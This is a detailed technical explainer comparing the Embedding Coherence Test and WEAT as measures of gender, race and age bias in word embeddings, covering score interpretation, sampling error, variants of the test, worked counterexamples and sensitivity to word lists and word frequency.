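Dev and Phillips compared order rather than distance to limit the influence of senses of "man" that have nothing to do with gender. The Spearman correlation removes some of this influence. A strictly increasing transformation of either list doesn't change it, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman rho metric* notes. If the extra senses lower the similarity of "man" to every profession by the same amount or proportion, the ranking doesn't change.

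This protection is incomplete because extra senses may not affect all professions equally. The use of "man" to mean humankind might bring the word closer to "philosopher" than to "plumber", and the rankings would then differ for a reason unrelated to stereotypes about jobs. Averaging several male words reduces the effect of any one word's oddities.

Using only the order of the similarities also discards their sizes, which a tester may want to know. Suppose four professions have similarities to "he" of 0.60, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.30, and each one's similarity to "she" is half as large. ECT is 1 because the orders agree, even though every profession is twice as similar to "he". If all eight similarities lay between 0.400 and 0.403, and the order for "she" were the reverse of the order for "he", ECT would be -1, although the differences are too small to matter for most purposes.

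### Reading the scale

A higher ECT score means less bias. Some papers print the score as a percentage, so 84.1 means 0.841.

An ECT score of 0 indicates a lot of bias, unlike a WEAT score of 0, which is neutral. At 0, a profession's rank for one group is uncorrelated with its rank for the other. With the four example words, the score is 0 if the order for "he" stays the same and the order for "she" becomes nurse, engineer, dancer, captain.

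Scores for real embeddings tend to be well above 0 even before debiasing, because words for men and words for women occur in many of the same contexts. Some professions are therefore close to both and others far from both. In *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) reported scores of 0.83 for gender, 0.69 for race and 0.30 for age for an embedding before debiasing. These scores don't establish that the embedding was most biased about age, because the race and age lists came from the WEAT paper, which uses first names for those groups. Names that are rare or have other meanings can distort a ranking even without any stereotype.

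Dev and Phillips's list of professions includes "actress", "nun" and "congressman", which are gendered by definition. Placing "actress" closer to female words reflects the word's meaning, but ECT counts the resulting difference in rank as bias. With such words in the list, a score of exactly 1 would mean that the embedding had lost some correct information.

The rank differences show which group a profession leans towards, but the ECT score doesn't. In the example, "engineer" has d = -3, so it ranks three places higher for "he" than for "she". A tester who publishes an ECT score can also list the professions with the largest positive and negative differences. Ranks are relative, though, so a profession can rank higher for men and still have a larger cosine with the female mean.

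There is no agreed threshold for calling an embedding biased. Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, described a GloVe embedding with a score of 0.84 as not biased according to ECT. Kirtane and Anand (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi*, treated a starting score of 0.86 for neutral Hindi job titles as a bias to remove, and Dev and Phillips had done the same with a score of about 0.80. These scores come from different word lists, and Lauscher and colleagues used a variant of the test, so a common cutoff would have little meaning. The safest comparison is between two embeddings tested with the same lists.

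### Sampling error

An ECT score depends on which words the tester ranks, and a short list makes it unstable. If two rankings of k words are unrelated, the Spearman correlation averages 0 and has a standard error of 1/√(k-1). For 16 words this is 0.26, and for 300 professions it is 0.06. Unrelated rankings of 16 words will therefore often score anywhere between about -0.5 and 0.5, while those of 300 words will mostly fall within 0.11 of zero.

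The standard error is smaller when the correlation is high, as it usually is in practice. The third column of the table below gives a rough 95% interval around a score of 0.80, calculated with a standard approximation, the Fisher transformation. The last column shows how much the score drops from 1 if one word moves from first place in one ranking to last place in the other while the other words keep their order. This drop is always 6/(k+1).

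| Ranked words | Standard error near 0 | 95% interval around 0.80 | Drop from one word moving from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.02 |

A long list of professions gives a steadier score but can hide a single severe stereotype. If "nurse" ranked first of 300 professions for women and last for men, and the other professions stayed in the same order, ECT would still be 0.98. The score measures how widespread the disagreement is, so a tester worried about one profession should look at that profession's ranks.

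The intervals are probably too narrow. They treat the ranked words as independent draws, but "doctor", "physician" and "surgeon" have similar vectors and tend to move up or down the rankings together, so 300 professions carry less information than 300 unrelated words would. The intervals also don't account for the choice of group words, which can shift both rankings at once.

For ten words or fewer, the normal approximation is poor, and the tester needs the exact distribution. Four words have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings are exact reverses with probability 1/24, or 0.04. Counting perfect agreement as equally extreme doubles this to 0.08. The correlation of -1 in the worked example is therefore weak evidence that the two orders are opposed in general. The WEAT effect size for the same words was also weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.17.

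Statistical software usually prints a p-value with a Spearman correlation, and this p-value is easy to misread in ECT. The null hypothesis is that the rankings are unrelated, so a small p-value with a positive score is evidence that they agree, whereas in WEAT a small p-value is evidence of bias. *AraWEAT* (Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues, 2020), a study of Arabic embeddings, reports both tests in one table and uses asterisks to mark WEAT effects and ECT correlations that are not significant. An asterisk on a WEAT effect means that the test found no clear bias, but on an ECT score it means that the test found no clear agreement between the rankings, which is a bad result for the embedding.

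Even a significant positive score shows only that the two rankings are related, which would be true for almost any two groups of people. A more useful reference point is the score the same embedding gets when there is no group difference. A tester can split the male words at random into two halves, run ECT on the halves, and repeat this several times. If those scores average 0.85, then a score of 0.83 between the male and female words is unremarkable. The halves contain fewer words than the full lists, so this reference point will be somewhat too low.

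### Variants that share the name

At least three other calculations appear in the literature under the name Embedding Coherence Test. They can give different scores for the same embedding, and one of them doesn't measure bias.

Lauscher and colleagues start from the four word lists of a WEAT test. In their gender test, the target sets contain science and art words, and the attribute sets contain male and female words. They average the science words into one vector and the art words into another, then combine the male and female words into a single list and rank it. Dev and Phillips did the reverse, averaging the group words and ranking the concept words. *AraWEAT* describes the change as collapsing the two attribute sets into one. *Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings* (2021) is unusually clear that the test was proposed in one paper and "later adjusted" in another.

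The reversed test needs the concept words sorted into two sets in advance, as WEAT does, whereas the original needs only a list of professions. Suppose the four example words have vectors of equal length. If the tester averages "engineer" with "captain" and "nurse" with "dancer", the first mean is closer to "he" and the second to "she", so the score is -1. If the tester averages "engineer" with "dancer" and "captain" with "nurse", both means are equally close to "he" and "she", so the ranks are tied and the correlation is undefined. The original ECT does not sort the professions, so it gives -1 however they are arranged.

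The variant also tends to rank few words. The gender test has eight male and eight female words, so the standard error of a correlation near zero is 0.26. Lauscher and colleagues report -0.24 for an embedding trained with CBOW, the form of word2vec that guesses a word from its neighbours. They call the embedding "extremely biased" and stress that the correlation is negative. The score is low enough to suggest that the science and art words order the group words very differently, but it is less than one standard error from zero, so it is only weak evidence that the true correlation is negative.

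A paper's notation doesn't reliably show which of the two versions of the test it uses. *AraWEAT* writes the ranked list as a union of two sets, and so does *VERB* (2021), which presents a tool for visualising debiasing. But *VERB* averages male and female words and ranks occupations, as in the original test. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which word lists each paper averages.

Many job titles in Hindi and Marathi have separate masculine and feminine forms, which ought to differ in how close they are to male and female words. Kirtane and Anand therefore test neutral and gendered titles separately. For neutral titles they use the original test, which they call ECT-n. For gendered titles they use ECT-g, which correlates the masculine titles' similarities to the male mean with their feminine counterparts' similarities to the female mean. A high score means that jobs whose masculine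 titles are especially close to male words tend to have feminine titles that are especially close to female words.

This avoids penalising an embedding for grammar, but ECT-g measures something different from ECT-n, and the two scores can move in opposite directions. When Kirtane and Anand removed the gender direction from their Marathi embedding, ECT-n rose from 0.51 to 0.61 while ECT-g fell from 0.43 to 0.22. They suggest that the method also removed gender from words that should have it.

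The ECT-g scores are probably computed from very few words. With eight pairs, the possible values of the Spearman correlation are 0.024 apart. Nine of the ten ECT-g scores in the paper are within 0.001 of one of those values, when only about one would be by chance. If there were only eight pairs, the standard error for a correlation near zero would be 0.38, and the fall in the Marathi score could easily be noise.

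**Comparing an embedding before and after debiasing.** Kocadag and colleagues used the before-and-after version described earlier, which measures how well debiasing preserves the rankings rather than how biased the embedding is. They applied it to more than 1,600 combinations of a gender word and a race word, comparing each with words for warmth and competence. The scores were all about 0.998 or higher, which means that debiasing barely altered the rankings. Under the original definition, scores this high would indicate almost no bias. The gentlest of the three debiasing methods usually scored highest.

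Kocadag and colleagues extend the work of Omrani and colleagues and compare the two sets of results, but warn that a direct comparison may not be valid because the studies debiased different terms. A more basic problem is that the two studies define the test differently. Omrani and colleagues correlate the rankings for two groups, so their unmodified embedding could score 0.83 for gender. In the newer version, the same embedding would score exactly 1 because it is unmodified, so the two sets of scores have no common scale.

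### The Embedding Quality Test

Dev and Phillips's companion measure, the Embedding Quality Test (EQT), uses the embedding to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as doctor is to ..." and reports the share of answers that are the original profession, its plural or a listed synonym. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. An answer of "chair" lowers the score as much as "nurse" does, so a low score can reflect poor analogies as well as bias.

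## Why the two scores can agree or contradict each other

WEAT produces a standardised difference and ECT a rank correlation, but a tester can compute both from the same two columns of numbers. Suppose the attribute sets A and B contain the group words, the target sets X and Y contain the concept words, and ECT ranks those same concept words. For each concept word w, the columns list f_A(w) and f_B(w), the mean cosines between w and the words in A and B respectively. WEAT subtracts the second column from the first and compares the differences for words in X with those for words in Y. ECT ranks the concept words by each column and correlates the two rankings.

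### From mean vectors to mean cosines

ECT as Dev and Phillips define it ranks words by an average of cosines weighted by vector length. If every group word's vector has length 1, the weights are equal. With m_A for the mean of the vectors in A, this gives:

$$\cos(w,m_A) = \frac{f_A(w)}{\|m_A\|}$$

The divisor ‖m_A‖ is the same for every concept word, so it doesn't affect the ranks.

WEAT keeps this factor, though. The square of ‖m_A‖ is the average cosine over all pairs of words in A, counting each word's pair with itself, so ‖m_A‖ is larger when the words in A resemble one another. Eight words with an average cosine of 0.60 to each other have a mean vector of length 0.81, while eight with an average of 0.30 have one of length 0.62. A profession with a cosine of 0.50 to both mean vectors would then have mean cosines of about 0.40 and 0.31 with the two lists, and WEAT would record a lean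 of 0.09 towards the more tightly clustered one. This could happen without any stereotype if one list of first names were less tightly clustered because several of its names were ambiguous.

If the tester does not first scale the vectors to equal length, ECT tends to give common group words the most weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work in which the squared length of a word's vector rises linearly with the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose the vector for "he" has length 6 and the vector for "grandfather" has length 3. "Soldier" has cosines of 0.55 and 0.20 with them, and "farmer" has 0.40 with both. "Farmer" has the higher mean cosine, 0.40 to 0.375, but "soldier" has the higher average when the cosines are weighted by vector length, 0.43 to 0.40. WEAT always uses unweighted cosines, so the two tests can differ even before they compare groups.

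Dev and Phillips averaged the vectors without scaling them to length 1. They advise against scaling because they think a vector's length carries information about how reliable it is. The identity is therefore exact only for scaled vectors or for sets of one word, as in the examples that follow.

### Two contradictory cases

In the first case, X = {engineer, captain}, Y = {nurse, dancer}, A = {he} and B = {she}:

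| Word | Set | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | Association s | Rank by "he" | Rank by "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| captain | X | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| nurse | Y | 0.40 | 0.42 | -0.02 | 3 | 3 |
| dancer | Y | 0.30 | 0.32 | -0.02 | 4 | 4 |

The mean associations are 0.02 and -0.02, and the population standard deviation of all four associations is 0.02, so the WEAT effect size is d = 0.04/0.02 = 2.0, the maximum. The p-value for WEAT is again 1/6 because the lists are so short. The two rankings are identical, so ECT = 1, the score for no bias.

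The second case uses the same words and sets but different similarities:

| Word | Set | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | Association s | Rank by "he" | Rank by "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 4 |
| captain | X | 0.30 | 0.60 | -0.30 | 4 | 1 |
| nurse | Y | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| dancer | Y | 0.35 | 0.55 | -0.20 | 3 | 2 |

Now each set contains one word that leans towards "he" and one that leans equally far towards "she". Both means are 0, so d = 0 and p = 0.67. The rankings are exact reverses of each other, so ECT = -1. The gaps are at least ten times as large as in the first case, yet WEAT has fallen from its maximum to its value for no bias. Grouping the words as {engineer, nurse} and {captain, dancer} would raise d back to 1.96 and leave ECT at -1.

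An example using BERT word vectors in the 2021 preprint by Schröder and colleagues seems to resemble the second case. With "footballer" and "bishop" in X and "hairdresser" and "sociologist" in Y, d was 1.73. When they replaced "bishop" with "lawmaker" and "sociologist" with "nurse", which they describe as more strongly stereotyped, d fell to 0.00002. If both words in X had leaned further towards the male terms than both words in Y, d would have been at least 1.0, whichever standard deviation they used. So at least one word must have leaned against the stereotype.

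The two tests have also contradicted each other in published debiasing work. Lauscher and colleagues found one embedding that scored as biased only on WEAT and another that did so only on ECT.

### What each score depends on

The effect size d is exactly twice the Pearson correlation (computed on values instead of ranks) between the associations s and a set of labels, +1 for each word in X and -1 for each word in Y. This holds if the two sets are equal in size and d uses the population standard deviation. The effect size therefore measures how well the tester's sorting of words into X and Y predicts which way their associations lean.

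For ECT, it helps to split the two columns differently. Let g(w) be the average of f_A(w) and f_B(w), which is how close the word is to both groups taken together. Then f_A(w) = g(w) + s(w)/2 and f_B(w) = g(w) - s(w)/2. If closeness and lean are uncorrelated across the words, the Pearson correlation between the columns is

$$r = \frac{V_g - V_s/4}{V_g + V_s/4}$$

where V_g and V_s are the variances of g and s. The Spearman correlation is usually similar when the values have no extreme outliers, so the formula gives a rough guide to ECT:

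| Standard deviation of s divided by that of g | Correlation between the columns |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 4 | -0.60 |

A score of about 0.80, which Dev and Phillips reported for their unmodified embedding, would mean that the spread of the leans was about two thirds of the spread of overall closeness. In the first constructed case, closeness varies a lot (from 0.31 to 0.59) and lean barely varies, so the rankings agree. In the second, all four words have a closeness of exactly 0.45, so only lean determines the order.

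The two tests therefore treat the size of the leans in nearly opposite ways. WEAT divides by the spread of the leans, so even tiny leans can give the maximum score if they follow the division into X and Y consistently. ECT compares that spread with the spread in the words' overall closeness to the two groups, which has little to do with bias. A tester can raise an ECT score just by adding professions that are far from both groups. Suppose the second case had four more ranked words, with similarities of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 to "he" and the same values for "she". The squared rank differences would still add up to 20, but with eight words ECT would be 0.76 instead of -1, even though the original four words would be no less biased.

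When word vectors cluster around one direction, both scores can change because they are computed from the same two columns of cosines. If every vector contained the same proportion of that common direction, the same linear rule would raise every cosine, and neither d nor ECT would change. But if some concept words contain more of it than others, those words rank higher in both columns, which tends to push ECT towards 1. If the words in A also contain more of it than the words in B, each concept word gains a false lean towards A in proportion to how much of the direction it contains, and d can rise or fall.

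Ono and colleagues tested this for WEAT, but not for ECT. They transformed the vectors of seven models so that the variance was equal in all directions, then ran the ten standard WEAT tests on each model. More than 30% of the 70 results became significant or stopped being significant. The comparison doesn't show whether the result before or after the transformation was right in each case.

### Bias that neither test detects

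An embedding can be biased even when both tests score it as unbiased, because both can miss a bias that all the occupations share. Suppose the similarities to "he" and "she" are 0.60 and 0.40 for "engineer", 0.50 and 0.31 for "captain", 0.40 and 0.20 for "nurse", and 0.30 and 0.11 for "dancer". The associations, which are the differences between the two similarities, are 0.20, 0.19, 0.20 and 0.19. The mean associations of X and Y are equal, so d = 0, and the occupations have the same ranking for "he" and "she", so ECT = 1. These scores indicate no bias, although all four occupations are about 0.2 closer to "he" than to "she".

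Schröder and colleagues call this kind of bias "skew", meaning that a set of words leans towards one group on average. They use "stereotype" for the case where different words lean by different amounts. They prove that d is certain to respond to stereotype only if the tester has sorted the words so that every word in X leans further in one direction than every word in Y. Their preprint doesn't analyse ECT, but the constructed cases show that a perfect ECT score rules out neither skew nor stereotype. ECT gives its no-bias score both in the example above, which is skewed, and in the first case, which contains a stereotype by their definition.

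A tester can check for skew by reporting the average of s over all the concept words, which is 0.195 here and uses values already computed for WEAT. The average needs careful interpretation, because a difference in the frequency or tightness of the two group lists can also shift every word the same way.

The two scores can also mislead when they agree that an embedding is biased, because neither reflects the absolute size of the gaps. Four words whose similarities all lie between 0.400 and 0.403 can produce a d of 1.79 and an ECT score of -1, so the raw difference between the means of X and Y should be reported alongside both scores.

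### What changes when the lists change places

Exchanging A and B, or X and Y, reverses the sign of d but leaves ECT unchanged. An embedding that places "nurse" and "dancer" near "he", and places "engineer" and "captain" near "she", could have the same ECT score as one with the familiar stereotype, even though d would be -1.96 for the first and 1.96 for the second. A debiasing method that overshoots and reverses a stereotype may therefore leave ECT unchanged.

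Exchanging the target pair with the attribute pair has a less obvious effect. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, describe an algorithm that searches an embedding for biased associations without a list of groups to test. For this purpose they write the WEAT statistic as a product of two difference vectors. With means in place of sums, and every vector scaled to length 1, their expression becomes the numerator of d:

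$$(\bar{X} - \bar{Y}) \cdot (\bar{A} - \bar{B})$$

Here each bar stands for the mean vector of a set. The order of the two factors makes no difference to the product, so exchanging the pairs leaves the numerator unchanged. The denominator changes, because it is the standard deviation over whichever words are the targets. The following table gives the similarities for an example with two words in every set:

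| | he (A) | John (A) | she (B) | Amy (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer (X) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| captain (X) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| nurse (Y) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| dancer (Y) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the occupations as targets, the associations are 0.05, 0.05, -0.05 and -0.05. The numerator is 0.10, d is 2.00 and p is 1/6. With the group words as targets, "he" has an association of 0.20 with X relative to Y, and the other three have 0. The numerator is still 0.10, but the standard deviation rises to 0.087, so d falls to 1.15. The p-value rises to 1/2 because every split that puts "he" in the first set gives the same statistic.

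Both results are correct. The first test shows that the pattern holds for all the occupations, and the second shows that it depends on a single group word. A tester who runs only the first would not learn that "John" and "Amy" show no difference. Running both arrangements takes little effort and tests the result against both kinds of words.

The choice of which words are targets and which are attributes also affects comparisons between papers. For careers and family, Dev and Phillips describe using the gendered words as attributes, while Caliskan and colleagues used them as targets. The d of 1.62 in Dev and Phillips and the 1.81 in the original paper therefore have different denominators, and they also come from embeddings trained on different texts.

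In ECT, the exchange produces the variant that Lauscher and colleagues use, which instead measures whether two sets of concept words rank the group words in the same order. In the first constructed case, with all vectors at length 1, "engineer" and "captain" have an average similarity of 0.55 to "he" and 0.53 to "she", while "nurse" and "dancer" have 0.35 and 0.37. "He" therefore ranks above "she" for the first pair but below it for the second, so the score is -1, where the original test gave 1. The change is this large because only two words are ranked, which allows no scores except 1 and -1. With a longer list of group words, the score would still depend on how the tester sorted the concept words.

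This exchange is easy to make by accident because tools name the word sets differently. *Embedding Coherence Test*, the help page for an R function, calls the ranked words "targets" and the averaged group words "attributes", while WEFE does the opposite.

### Reading the two scores together

The readings below apply when both tests use the same embedding, group words and concept words, and ECT is in its original form. Published pairs of scores may not meet these conditions. Dev and Phillips computed WEAT from eight career words and eight family words but ECT from nearly 300 professions, so their two scores could differ simply because the words differ. The before-and-after version of ECT used by Kocadag and colleagues doesn't fit the table because it doesn't compare two groups.

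An ECT score is "high" or "low" relative to the score the same embedding gives for two random halves of one group's words. The sign of d indicates only the direction of the association.

| WEAT effect size | ECT score | Possible readings | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | High | Little bias in these words, or all of them lean towards the same group | The average association over all concept words |
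| Far from 0 | High | Small but consistent gaps that follow the X/Y division, or larger gaps hidden by big differences in closeness | The raw difference between the means of X and Y |
| Near 0 | Low | Bias that cuts across the X/Y division, or noise among words that are about equally close to both groups | The words with the largest rank differences, and the size of their gaps |
| Far from 0 | Low | The stereotype in the lists accounts for much of the difference between the groups, though the gaps may still be tiny | The raw difference, and WEAT with targets and attributes exchanged |

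## Choosing word lists, settings and software

The words a user chooses, how they look them up and which program they run can each change the score on either test. The main reliability studies examine WEAT, or the single-word association s used to compute it. None of them tests ECT, so users have to infer from its formula how these choices affect its score.

### Pairs of gendered words or first names

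English has word pairs, such as "he" and "she", that differ in little besides gender. Many other groups have no such pairs, and Dev and Phillips, like Caliskan and colleagues, used names to represent those groups. Even for gender, the choice of pair matters a lot.

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions in the Google News word2vec embedding with ten gender pairs, one pair at a time. Their score equals s when each attribute set contains one word. Whether a profession leaned male or female often depended on the pair. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45, and only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. On average, 69% of switches from one pair to another moved a profession's score by at least 0.053, which is one standard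 deviation of the scores of about 48,000 common words. When s and RIPA used the same pair, they mostly gave the same direction (kappa 0.83), so the choice of pair mattered more than the choice between these two formulas.

These figures don't apply directly to d or ECT, because neither measure changes when all the words shift by the same amount. Only changes in how the professions compare with one another would affect the two measures, and Zhang and colleagues don't report those changes separately.

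Both tests also average over several group words, which should make their scores more stable than scores from a single pair. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested 23 gender pairs on skip-gram and GloVe embeddings trained on two Reddit forums and a set of Wikipedia articles. They scored words with s, RIPA and a measure based on nearest neighbours, but not with WEAT's d. Agreement across the pairs was mostly acceptable, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7.

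That need not conflict with the result of Zhang and colleagues, because alpha measures the reliability of the average and rises with the number of items. If the pairs' scores have equal variance, 23 pairs reach an alpha of 0.7 with an average correlation between pairs of only 0.09. With an average correlation of 0.30, alpha would be 0.77 for eight pairs and 0.91 for 23. Individual pairs can therefore disagree badly while their average is fairly stable, which is a good reason not to run either test with "he" and "she" alone.

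Zhang and colleagues found that neutral opposites such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man" were the most robust pairs. Du and colleagues found that singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" gave more repeatable scores than their plurals.

Lists of names can separate two groups less clearly than lists of family terms. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias measurement. For pairs of lists, they took the direction from one list's mean vector to the other's, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and measured how far apart the two lists fell in that ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this measure "coherence", but it is unrelated to ECT. In an embedding of Wikipedia articles, female and male family terms scored 0.909. Lists of names meant to represent Black and White Americans scored 0.050, partly because both lists included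 "harris" and "robinson".

Such shared words affect the two tests differently. In WEAT, if the attribute sets contain the group words and are equal in size, a word in both sets cancels out of every association. The numerator shrinks, but d is the same as it would be without the word. In ECT, the shared word brings the two mean vectors closer together, which usually raises the score towards 1. An embedding can therefore look less biased on ECT just because the lists overlap.

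Two lists can be hard to tell apart even if they share no words. Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial lists and found that the more similar two lists were, the less of their difference a single direction captured (r = -0.67). When van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, they found the same trend in Wikipedia and New York Times text, but in book reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed. The trend concerns bias directions computed from matched pairs, which also depend on how the words are paired, whereas WEAT and ECT do not.

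### Choosing the concept words

A concept list can contain the bias it is supposed to detect. Antoniak and Mimno found "mom" in a published list for domestic work, where it would tie the concept to women in any embedding. They also found "cancer" in a list of unpleasant words, which some texts may mention more often in connection with one group for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Such a word shifts the mean of its set in WEAT, while in ECT it shifts one item in the ranking, which matters most when the list is short.

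A word list that works in one corpus may fail in another. Du and colleagues checked whether the words in six of WEAT's eight-word lists had consistent gender scores. The mathematics list was consistent in a science forum, but in a history forum its consistency was low and varied widely with the algorithm and scoring rule. Inconsistent words lower d by spreading out the associations within a target set. The words ranked in ECT don't have to form a single concept, so a varied list of professions works well.

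The permutation test doesn't protect against a bad choice of list, because it only reshuffles the words the tester chose. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing several lists for the same concept. They measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words, in embeddings of romance reviews and of history and biography reviews. The romance results were similar for all six lists, but the history and biography results varied widely. A scholar comparing how the two genres portray women could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the list.

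### Unequal lists and missing words

WEAT's two target sets should be equal in size, but its attribute sets need not be. If the effect size d is computed with the population standard deviation, its maximum is 1/√(p(1-p)), where p is the share of the target words in X. This maximum is 2 for equal sets and only slightly higher for sets of eight and six (2.02) or eight and four (2.12). With unequal sets, the random splits in the permutation test must also keep the original sizes. ECT does not require lists of equal size, but the mean of a short list is noisier than that of a long one.

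Sets often become unequal by accident because the embedding lacks some of the words. By default, WEFE drops missing words without a warning and returns "not a number" only if a set loses more than 20% of its words. A set of eight can lose one word without the user noticing, but gives "not a number" if it loses two. Kocadag and colleagues replaced missing words with close synonyms or removed them. Synonyms keep the lists long, but with either method the tested list differs slightly from the published one.

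In ECT, a missing group word affects the score more than a missing ranked word, such as a profession. Leaving out a group word shifts the group's mean vector and changes every similarity in that group's ranking, whereas a missing ranked word only drops out of both rankings. In WEAT, if a target word is missing, the tester can remove one from the other set to keep the sizes equal. Anyone comparing embeddings should use only the words that all of them contain, so that the scores come from the same lists.

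### Capital letters and plurals

Some embeddings have separate vectors for "professor", "Professor" and "PROFESSOR". Zhang and colleagues tested whether different forms of 230 profession names leaned towards the same gender as the ordinary form. Averaged over ten gender word pairs, agreement with the ordinary form (kappa) was 0.58 for an initial capital, 0.46 for plurals and 0.29 for all capitals. With "she" and "he", for example, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female.

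Capitalising the group words had a similar effect. Agreement between the lower-case and capitalised versions of a pair was 0.65 for "she" and "he", but 0.03 for "gal" and "guy", barely better than chance. "Guy" is also a man's name, so the capitalised version may be measuring something else.

Other embeddings contain only lower-case words. They merge the name "Grace" with the noun, and a search for "Grace" finds nothing unless the program lower-cases it first. WEFE doesn't do this by default. A user can set it to try the original spelling and then the lower-case one, and to keep either the first match or all matches. Keeping all matches may put both "Professor" and "professor" into a set, giving that word twice the weight of the others.

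### How word frequency distorts the scores

Word vectors reflect how common a word is as well as the contexts it occurs in. To isolate the effect of frequency, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, shuffled the words of English Wikipedia. This kept each word's frequency but removed its context, including any stereotypes. They trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on five shuffled copies and calculated s with WEAT's eight male and eight female terms. Common words were still closer to the male terms, and the effect was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. In GloVe, rare words were closer to the female terms.

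The likely cause is that the male terms are more common. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, and the eight male terms together are about three times as frequent as the eight female ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected gender pairs to avoid this problem because the two words in each pair would be about equally common, but in Wikipedia even "man" is nearly twice as frequent as "woman".

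A difference in frequency between the concept words in X and Y distorts d. If the career words in a corpus were much more common than the family words, they could be more strongly associated with male words even without any stereotype. This false association would mostly cancel out if the two sets were similar in frequency.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of a single word. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until it occurred about 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed almost as common as before. They then recalculated s for more than 4,000 words with "she" and "he" as the only group words. The three algorithms responded differently:

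- In GloVe, the order of the words could reverse. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look male.
- In fastText, every word eventually leaned female. To the extent that the words shifted equally, d and ECT would not change.
- In skip-gram, the change was mostly confined to common words.

The GloVe result is the most worrying for ECT, because words of similar frequency tend to have more similar vectors in that embedding. If the male words are common and the female words rare, common professions will move up the male ranking and rare professions up the female one, and ECT will fall even if there is no stereotype. If both groups of words are common, common professions will move up both rankings and ECT will rise. Neither Valentini study measured this, so the size of the effect on ECT is unknown.

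*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence about WEAT. The researchers used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, adapted a word2vec embedding to each area, and ran WEAT with Black and White names and pleasant and unpleasant words. An area's WEAT score correlated at 0.23 with its residents' average racial bias on the IAT. Standard controls such as poverty, education and population barely changed the correlation, but controlling for the relative frequency of Black names cut it to 0.06, which was no longer significant.

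Where few Black people live, Black names are rarer on Twitter, and WEAT measures more anti-Black bias. One proposed explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones and embeddings place words of similar frequency near each other, so rare names end up closer to unpleasant words.

The four other measures of racial attitudes and segregation followed the same pattern, and van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains every correlation. This conclusion is a little too strong for residential segregation, where the coefficient lost significance but went only from -0.19 to -0.12. Still, three of the five original correlations ran in the unexpected direction, with less WEAT bias in areas where racial resentment was higher, which also suggests that the scores weren't tracking prejudice.

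A tester can reduce the problem by choosing word lists with similar frequencies. For a ready-made embedding, the tester can use frequency ranks instead of counts. A tester who has the training text can also shuffle it, train a second embedding on the shuffled text and run both tests on that embedding. Any bias the tests detect in it comes from the method, because the shuffled text has no associations to measure.

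Scores for very rare words are also less repeatable. In skip-gram embeddings of Wikipedia articles, Du and colleagues found poor repeatability for 0.1% of the full vocabulary, compared with 0.01% of a list of 10,000 common words. Both shares are so small that systematic distortion is a bigger concern than random noise for most lists.

### Normalising the vectors

Scaling every vector to length 1 leaves WEAT unchanged but can change ECT, as in the earlier example with words about family life. WEFE does not scale vectors by default, so a user who turns scaling on should report it.

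Some other transformations change the scores on both tests. Ono and colleagues, for instance, use 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text to estimate the transformation they apply before WEAT. Another sample would give a somewhat different transformation, so a tester who uses this method has to name the sample as well.

### Training the embedding again

Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, measured the effect on WEAT itself. They trained each of three algorithms three times on a Wikipedia sample of 46 million words and ran eight of the original tests. The table gives the lowest and highest results for four of them:

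| Target sets | fastText | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.15 to 1.17 | 1.25 to 1.37 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Mathematics, arts | 0.84 to 0.86 | 1.10 to 1.16 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| Mental, physical disease | -0.94 to -0.93 | 1.34 to 1.43 | 1.20 to 1.40 |
| Young, old people's names | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.87 to 1.16 | -0.04 to 0.06 |

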